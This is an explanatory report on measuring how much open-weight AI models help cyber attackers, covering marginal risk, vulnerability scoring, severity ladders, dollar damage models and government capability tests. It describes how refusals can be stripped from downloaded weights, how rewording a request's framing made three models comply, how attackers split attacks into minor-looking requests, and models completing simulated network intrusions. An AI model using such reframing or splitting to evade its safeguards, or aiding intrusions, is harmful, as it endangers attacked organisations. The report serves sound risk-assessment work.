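# Measuring how much open-weight AI models help cyber attackers: severity, exploitability, mitigation and public benefit

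## What an assessment of an open-weight model's cyber risk has to answer

A large language model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, or weights. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Meta's Llama series and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and users can only send requests and receive answers through an interface the developer controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models keep private (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). This difference matters little for security, because the weights alone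 are enough to run and change the model.

The same skill in a model often helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a model that finds flaws in a program is useful to the people who maintain it and to someone who wants to break into it. Developers, governments and researchers therefore try to judge, ideally before the weights are public, how much a model would help attackers. That judgement matters more as open-weight models improve. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed-weight models on cyber tasks by only 4 to 7 months.

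### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a closed-weight model controls all access to it, so it can log requests and look for abuse, filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts, repair safeguards (measures that stop or detect misuse) and, as a last resort, switch the model off. Publishing the weights ends that control, and AISI describes the loss as permanent. The published model keeps its trained refusals, meaning its learned tendency to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove them easily.

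*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines what a developer can still do after releasing a model's weights. The developer can ask hosting sites to take the files down, which stops new downloads there. It cannot remove the copies people already have, and those people can share them directly between computers. Companies that run open-weight models as a service know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover anyone who uses private hardware.

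Repairs have the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that the host of a closed-weight model can correct a fault for everyone at once, while a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it. Attackers have no reason to install the corrected version. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision.

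Closed models also carry risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers have weakened these models' safeguards through the developers' own services for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A developer who sees every request still has to guess whether someone hunting for flaws is a defender or an attacker. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced groups. But one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

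### Capability, willingness, uplift and risk

Arguments about whether a model is "dangerous" tend to run together four different things.

Capability is what a model can do under serious testing. AISI, for example, gives models short security tasks, graded by how much experience a human would need to complete them. It also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can stage attacks safely. A high score describes only how the model performed on the test, which does not involve a real attacker.

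Willingness is whether the model answers or refuses. It matters a good deal for a closed-weight model, which users cannot retrain at will, but much less for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to look at what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, regardless of how the model behaves on the day of its release.

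Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than the same attacker would without it. An uplift claim therefore means nothing until the assessor has specified two things. The first is the threat actor, the kind of attacker the assessment assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants evaluators to record these before testing, much as medical researchers file their analysis plan before a trial. The choice of threat actor matters because the same answer may be useless to an expert who already knows it and to a beginner who cannot follow it, but very useful to someone in between.

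An assessment also has to specify the baseline, which is the tools and information the attacker has without the model. For cyber attacks, that baseline is already high. Kapoor and colleagues mention fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether one can break into a system. Both are older than today's language models. A test that compares an attacker using a model with an attacker who has no tools or information will therefore overstate how much the model helps.

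Risk to society is a larger quantity again. It depends on how many attackers take the model up, how often they strike and succeed, what each success costs, and how defenders respond. The usual way to isolate a release's share is marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing models, tools and information already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it:

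1. Name the threat and the threat actor.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could answer the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis of automated flaw-finding judged the marginal risk low, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgment was about the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a more recent survey of the field, still treats the added risk of open-weight over closed-weight models as unclear.

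Assessing only marginal risk can also hide a rise in total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises this problem: each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can each look acceptable while the total grows. An assessor also can't work out marginal risk just from knowing that one model came out four months after another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, treats three things separately: the lag between release dates, the time attackers need to switch models, and the harm done by people who would attack only because a model is free and easy to get.

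### Four questions

Most of the evidence in an assessment falls under four questions. Severity is how much harm follows if the attack that the model assists succeeds. Exploitability is how easily a given attacker can turn the model's capability into a working attack. Mitigation availability is whether developers or defenders have measures that still reduce the harm after release. Public benefit is what defenders, researchers and other users gain from the model being openly available.

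A model's capability and willingness both affect exploitability, and uplift is the most direct measure of exploitability. Assessing risk to society requires considering severity, exploitability and mitigation together. Public benefit is not part of any of the four concepts that people confuse (capability, willingness, uplift and risk to society), which may be why assessments of danger so often leave it out.

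### How security teams rate a software flaw

Much of this vocabulary comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The current edition is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, an association of security response teams. An analyst starts with two sets of base metrics. The exploitability metrics record whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet or needs physical access to the machine, and whether the attack requires an account, a way past built-in protections, or a mistake by a user. The impact metrics record how a successful attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of other systems that depend on it. A formula combines these metrics into a score from 0 to 10, and each score has a severity rating, such as "high" for 7.0 to 8.9 and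 "critical" for 9.0 and above.

CVSS version 4.0 rates the availability of working exploits separately, under Exploit Maturity, because it changes over time. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain something the owner did not permit. An analyst enters "Attacked" if there are reports of attacks or if tools that simplify them exist, "Proof-of-Concept" if only demonstration code is public, and "Unreported" if there is no sign of either. If the analyst has no information, the score is calculated as if the value were "Attacked". FIRST includes the metric because easy-to-use exploit code brings in unskilled attackers, which is much the same reason people worry about open-weight models.

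Older versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) had a metric for whether a fix was available. CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* lists its values as official fix, temporary fix, workaround and "unavailable". In version 2 these values were multipliers. A web-server flaw with a base score of 9.0 fell to 8.1 if only demonstration code was in circulation, and to 7.0 once the vendor had also issued an official fix. The reduction for a fix was small because not everyone would have installed it. Version 4.0 removed the metric, according to FIRST's list of changes, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a blog post by the security company Finite State on the preview of that version, attributes the removal to analysts almost always entering the same value, though this is a vendor's interpretation and not an official account.

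Organisations can now adjust a CVSS score for their own defences, such as by lowering it for a flawed machine kept on an isolated network. Few published scores reflect these local adjustments. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only base scores, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* includes the warning that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

### Where the comparison breaks down

CVSS is partly useful for assessing an open-weight model. It rates harm separately from how easy that harm is to cause, and FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it, so that readers can see how the score was reached. An assessment of a model would do well to adopt both practices.

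A software patch closes a flaw on every machine that installs it, and the people who install it are the ones at risk. A fix to a downloaded model would work only if the attacker installed it. Defenders can still repair the software that the model might help someone attack, which reduces the harm but leaves the model unchanged.

CVSS also doesn't measure benefit. It doesn't have to, because a software flaw is useful only for breaking in, and nobody loses anything when it is fixed. An assessment of an open-weight model does have to consider benefit, because people use the model to write code, answer questions and translate documents, and its ability to find flaws may be worth more to defenders than to attackers.

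The most awkward difference concerns the attacker's knowledge. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability". This is sensible for rating a flaw, because the score then doesn't depend on who is attacking. But a model supplies knowledge, so a method that assumes every attacker already has perfect knowledge cannot measure uplift.

Some evidence suggests that the scores work poorly even for a use closer to their original one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three similar schemes to 56 attacks on language models, such as tricking a model into ignoring its rules, and found that the scores hardly varied between types of attack. They studied attacks on models, not attacks carried out with a model's help, so the finding is only suggestive here.

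### Whether anyone already scores all four

Several published instruments cover part of what such an assessment has to answer, and the framework by Tse and colleagues comes closest to covering all of it. It considers the deployment environment, the threat source, the model's enabling capability and society's resilience, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Tse and colleagues also describe the benefits of openness at length and ask developers to weigh them, but they give no scale for doing so, and they prefer a holistic judgement to a test for each dimension. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, and state that they provide no mechanism for trading benefits against it.

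Company practice is no more complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer that rates each harm by likelihood, severity and observability. These criteria leave out public benefit, and the paper criticises the developer for not making clear how it arrives at the scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says firms must also weigh how their models help defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares gains with losses, but only in theory, and the evidence is not enough to determine some of its main quantities.

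None of these instruments scores a model on severity, exploitability, mitigation availability and public benefit together, and no other instrument in general use appears to do so. The four questions are a way to organize existing work, not an established standard.

A hypothetical case shows why the answers need to stay separate. Suppose a small open-weight model is good at one task, marking the outdated versions in a list of a hospital's installed software. Severity is high because an attack through outdated hospital software could interrupt care. Exploitability is low for an outsider, who doesn't have the list and would still need a working attack even with the outdated versions marked. The developer cannot recall the model, but the hospital can mitigate the risk by updating its software. Public benefit is high because the hospital can run the model on site without sharing the list with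 anyone. If the attacker is instead a former employee who kept a copy of the list, exploitability rises somewhat, but severity and public benefit don't change.

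## Severity: how much harm the assisted attack could do

An attack that stops a hospital from treating patients is worse than one that steals a shop's customer list, and an assessor has to say roughly how much worse. Published work does this either with ranked categories or with an estimate in dollars. Categories are quick to apply and can cover deaths and social disruption as well as money. Dollar estimates are easier to check against real events, but they take much more work, and those published so far are very uncertain.

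### A ladder of categories

The AI security company Irregular has published a detailed scale for rating the severity of cyber misuse, called Offensive Risk. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, which they wrote to help developers decide which requests a model should refuse. A rater assumes that the person making a request is an attacker and that the model complies, then judges how much harm could result.

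| Level | Harm | Spread | Reversal | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or none | Only reputation or private data | Stays with the first targets | Full, with little effort | Likely, and early enough to prevent or limit the harm |
| Low | Limited losses or exposed data for small groups | Mostly within particular systems | Largely possible with dedicated effort | Moderate to high chance |
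| Medium | Significant losses, a substantial data breach or major disruption | Moderate | Partial, over months | Mixed; skilled attackers may escape notice at first |
| High | Major losses, widespread breaches or harm to critical infrastructure | Across supply chains, sectors or regions | Difficult, with some permanent effects | Perhaps only after significant harm |
| Critical to catastrophic | Massive disruption, possibly with deaths or the collapse of essential services | Across nations | Largely impossible | Often only after severe harm has begun |

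The rater also considers how soon the harm would occur, and both the likely and the extreme outcomes. An attack doesn't have to match every description in a row to belong there. Linder and colleagues give no rule for cases where the descriptions point to different rows, such as a very large loss that the victim can fully reverse. They present the framework as a synthesis of expert judgement and do not claim it is an objective measure.

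In their examples, tightening the permissions on a company's cloud account carries negligible risk. Stealing stored passwords rates medium because the thief could use them to get into many other systems. Interfering with a hospital's backup power rates at the top end of the scale because it could kill people.

The chance of detection can change a severity rating. The paper compares two nearly identical requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows computers and the other on a brand of network equipment. Three older schemes for classifying the stages of an attack treat the requests as the same. Irregular's experts rated the Windows request low, partly because antivirus software would probably catch any abuse, and the network equipment request medium, partly because detection is weaker on such equipment.

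Linder and colleagues define Offensive Risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, though elsewhere in the paper they describe it as the harm from a completed attack. They mention splitting it into its components as future work. An assessor who uses the scale for an open-weight model should split it, because likelihood depends on who is attacking and belongs under exploitability. Otherwise the assessor would count likelihood twice.

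### The rest of Irregular's framework

Harm is one of five things raters judge under the framework. Offensive Action Contribution is the share of the attacker's work that the model would do, from almost none to nearly all. Raters consider how much work would remain, not just how many steps. If a request could serve several attacks, they rate its contribution to the one it would help most. Technical Complexity is the level of skill in the model's answer, from a non-expert's to that of someone with ten or more years in security. Together, contribution and complexity indicate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success. The increase is large if the model does most of a job that would otherwise need an expert, and small if anyone could have found the answer with a web search.

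The framework also considers what legitimate users would lose if the model refused. Defensive Benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security, from negligible to essential. Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users is how often defenders make such a request in their normal work. Frequency matters because the benefit adds up over many ordinary users. Linder and colleagues instead assess harm one answer at a time, because a small number of capable attackers cause much of it.

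A developer can turn the five ratings into a rule for which requests to allow. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows a request only if its Offensive Risk is low and its Defensive Benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues warn that this would block many legitimate requests. The other two policies use all five ratings and allow more.

The experts developed these dimensions by writing example requests, rating them, and looking for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They revised the definitions until they found no obvious counterexamples. They disagreed little about contribution, but the paper calls the frequency ratings highly subjective because the experts relied on experience at different employers. Raters had to ignore what users said about their intentions. Three leading models had refused a request with one introduction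 but complied when it had a different one.

A refusal policy does little to restrain people who have a model's weights. The scale of harm is still useful, but it applies to single requests, and an open-weight model will answer any number of them. Attackers can also split an attack into requests that each look minor. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as the kind of case where judging each request separately is not enough. They recommend adding controls that assess requests together, but a developer cannot impose these on a copy running on someone else's machine.

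### Average harm and worst-case harm

The same answer from a model might contribute to a minor attack or a disastrous one. Linder and colleagues suggest listing the attacks the answer could plausibly support and estimating, for each one, how much it would contribute and how much harm would follow. The assessor can then average the results or use the worst one. The paper leaves that choice open, although it can determine the assessment's conclusion.

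A small fraction of cyber attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The typical attack then costs $100,000, the average is about $10 million, and the worst is $1 billion. These three figures would probably fall on different rungs of the severity ladder, even though they describe the same set of attacks.

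Ransom demands show a milder version of the same pattern. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by the security company Sophos of firms with revenue between $10 million and $50 million. The median demand was $330,000, but the mean was $1.7 million, about five times as much, because a few demands were very large.

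An assessor who looks only at typical attacks will miss most of the harm. But looking only at the worst case gives every capable model the same rating, because almost any security skill could conceivably contribute to a disaster. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. This measure accounts for rare disasters without treating them as certain, but it requires a numerical model.

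### From a scenario to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build such a model. Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI is the first author of both papers, which appeared in December 2025. The methodology paper objects that AI companies set thresholds for what an AI model can do rather than for the damage that may follow. It also argues that numbers make mistakes easier to find. Anyone can compare a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage with the next year's losses, but a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to disprove. Regulators in other industries already set numerical limits. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

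The method has six steps. The modellers begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then break each scenario into factors that they can estimate, and in the cyber models the factors fit together like this:

Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Third, the modellers use incident data, surveys and expert review to estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Fourth, they choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, such as its results on a set of test tasks. Fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible damage.

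Estimating the chance that an attack succeeds takes the most work. For each scenario, the modellers select the necessary stages of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in how finely to divide an attack. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and their answers show where AI helps most. But a detailed list of stages leaves out routes that a real attacker might take, and two experts may picture different attacks while answering the same question.

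The cyber paper applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. The scale runs from OC1 (an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend) to OC5 (the most capable states). OC3 is roughly ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. The last column of the table gives the estimated effect of the best AI available in autumn 2025, compared with no useful AI.

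| Attacker | Attack | Target | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Higher (largest proportional rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Small and medium-sized organisations with valuable data | Higher |
| OC2 | Theft and sale of login details | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading online services | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Higher |
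| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Government, defence and communications | Lower |

The two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers. They come from simulated experts, which are language models playing security specialists. Some of their written reasons did mention that the AI tools of the time could mislead or hinder an attacker, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Some of the original estimates had a long tail of very high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Removing the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

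### One ransomware scenario in numbers

In their published workings, Murray and colleagues estimate how many groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms through a software flaw, then both steal data and lock systems for ransom. They start with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks, and assume that some 200 of these are groups of about ten people. They estimate that 40 per cent of these groups attack small and medium-sized firms, that 40 per cent of those both steal data and lock systems, and that 29 per cent of those that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups.

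The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because attackers don't publish their failures. The estimates for each group are 150 a year based on working hours, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. The modellers settle on 200, giving the most weight to working hours.

To succeed, an attempt has to get through nine uncertain stages. The modellers put the chance of passing each stage at between 50 and 90 per cent, and multiplying these gives a 6.4 per cent chance of overall success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom, including the 70 per cent of victims who pay nothing.

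With the cost rounded to $0.8 million, the result is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year without AI. As a check, the modellers take the ransom income implied by these figures and scale it up to cover all ransomware attackers. They get about $600 million, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024.

Multiplying the inputs gives a single damage figure, but the inputs are very uncertain. The modellers' range for the number of groups is 1 to 40, which would move the annual damage from about $10 million to about $410 million if nothing else changed.

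For attackers with the best AI of autumn 2025, the simulation estimates average annual damage at between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, with a 5 per cent chance that the value is lower and a 5 per cent chance that it is higher. The range reflects the estimators' uncertainty about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. Subtracting the $102 million from this range would not give the damage due to AI, because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, while the range comes from a simulation.

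In this scenario, AI adds little to severity in the narrow sense of the damage from one successful attack. The simulated experts put the most likely recovery cost at about $700,000 with AI, compared with an assumed $650,000 without it. A small difference is plausible because the cost of restoring a firm's systems depends mostly on the firm. Across the nine scenarios, no single factor accounts for the increases in damage.

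### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each factor, the experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The scenario required 50 such answers from each expert.

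The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts with five invented professional backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, and the human experts expected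 much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. The range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion comes from the simulated experts, so the human panel would have put it higher.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures directly for decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers have full use of an AI model's abilities, which is nearly true for an open-weight model but overstates the risk from a closed-weight model with working safeguards. The baseline is a world with no useful AI, so the results do not measure the marginal risk of one more release. The risk models also leave out most of what defenders would do in response to more attacks. They count only economic damage, so they cannot treat deaths separately, as Irregular's ladder does.

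The estimates' figures for AI capability are also out of date. The best systems of autumn 2025 solved 55 per cent of the tasks in one of the two test sets and 12.5 per cent in the other. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

### What the record shows about actual misuse

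Records of real attacks would be the best check on these estimates, but they cover closed models much more than open-weight ones. Anthropic has published an analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity involving AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Google has found malicious programs that call its Gemini models while running. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. OALABS Research could reconstruct that case because it had a copy of the hacker's working files.

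The evidence on open-weight models is less direct. According to the same Lawfare article, attackers cannot simply ask these models to run a whole campaign, but the models do speed up experts' work, including the search for software flaws. This is one writer's assessment and could soon be out of date.

Security companies also monitor what criminals write to each other. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026 that discuss or advertise AI for criminal purposes, and finds that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI. The count covers all kinds of AI, and a post may be an advertisement or a boast, so it indicates interest rather than the number of attacks. Transmit Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 per cent more often than any other model, and suggests that criminals like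 hosted products because they are convenient and need no equipment. That explanation is reasonable, but how often people mention a product is a poor guide to what they use in an attack.

This evidence supports the claim that open-weight models are available to criminals and help some skilled attackers. It does not show how many victims there were, how much money was lost, or what the same attackers would have achieved without the models.

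Some of the gap will be hard to close, because nobody can monitor copies of a model that run on private machines. The victim of a break-in usually can't tell which model helped, if any did. Murray and colleagues add that many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that nobody can report an attack they haven't noticed. A low number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely use open-weight models, and comparing it with the number for closed models would be misleading.

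Even good records can omit the behaviour that matters most for severity. Anthropic could match all its observations to categories in MITRE ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entries for attacks that an AI system directs without human intervention. Anthropic thinks this behaviour distinguishes the most dangerous attackers and determines how fast and how widely they can operate. The nine damage models take their attack stages from the same catalogue, so they may omit it too.

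## What capability tests show about open-weight models

Most evidence on what open-weight models can do comes from tests, because records of real attacks show little about these models. Evaluators give a model a security problem in an isolated computer environment and see how far it gets. They usually run the model as an agent, connected to tools that let it run commands, see the output and try again. These tests measure capability but not uplift, which requires trials with people.

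AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research organisation Epoch AI have published comparisons of open-weight and closed-weight models on cyber tasks. Between July and December 2026, they mostly put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap changed little, but the open-weight models improved a lot. In June, the best of them typically got only a third of the way through a simulated attack on a weakly defended network. By December, one could sometimes complete an attack on a network with antivirus software on every machine.

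### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A narrow task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, where a model can reach it only by solving the problem. A computer can then mark the result without human judgement, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

AISI has 96 narrow tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of the 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. The hardest tasks are only about a ninth of the 70, so an average score mostly reflects beginner and mid-level work. Each model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, which limits how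 much work it can do.

A cyber range tests whether a model can link many steps into a single attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* averages results over ten runs for most models, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Evaluators measure progress by counting completed steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

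Evaluators also report how many runs reach the end, which can give a different impression from the average. A model that always stops halfway, at step 16, has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and fails immediately in the rest, but only the second steals the data. Because the steps must be done in order, testing a model that cannot complete step 11 does not show whether it could do step 12.

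### The gap in July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, which it considered candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they came out. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap with closed models was 6 to 10 months.

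GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore combines two results for GLM-5.2, about four months on narrow tasks and almost seven on ranges, and is not a margin of error. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on this range, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work even when new.

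AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. An attacker could perhaps keep the model on track with better software around it, but probably couldn't make up for missing skill that way.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines scores from four sets of tasks and finds the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, but well behind those of the newest closed models at the time. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 65.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 70.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

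### Kimi K3 and the development of exploits

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together, partly with ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each flaw, but it doesn't have to find the flaw, because the evaluators give it a flawed copy of V8 and the fix.

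CAISI awards up to 16 flags for each flaw. The lower flags are for results such as crashing the program, and the highest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target and so take control of it. A model's score is the percentage of all available flags it captures.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 on a benchmark of 41 flaws. Kimi K3 earned all of its credit for results short of arbitrary code execution, which it achieved on none of the flaws. The most capable closed models achieved it on 20 on average. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of only 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more convincing.

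Other open-weight models had struggled at the same point. *ExploitBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in May, sorts outcomes into levels and credits each model with its best of three runs on each flaw. Versions of Kimi, MiniMax and GLM stopped at the same level as Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. Most of the leading closed models stopped one level higher, and only Mythos Preview regularly reached the top level.

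The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason for this weakness. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so training data drawn from Claude would contain few examples of this work. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence about how Moonshot trained the model.

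Open-weight models as a group did not have this weakness for long. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. As with ExploitBench, it started from a fix and did not have to find an unknown flaw, but the target was a current browser with a very large number of users.

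Kimi K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 in The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11. The most capable US models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of their ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it network access.

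### Harder ranges in late 2026

Models were now finishing The Last Ones often enough that AISI needed harder ranges. It used three harder ranges to compare Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models of June 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach that level. The results below come from two summaries of AISI's findings: Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) and Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

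| Range | Set-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine and stricter logins; the model starts inside the network | 3 of 10 runs complete; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs complete; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Up-to-date software and accounts with fewer privileges; the model starts outside, facing one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 runs complete | None of 10 complete; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
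| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known way in | None of 12 runs complete | None of 12 runs complete |

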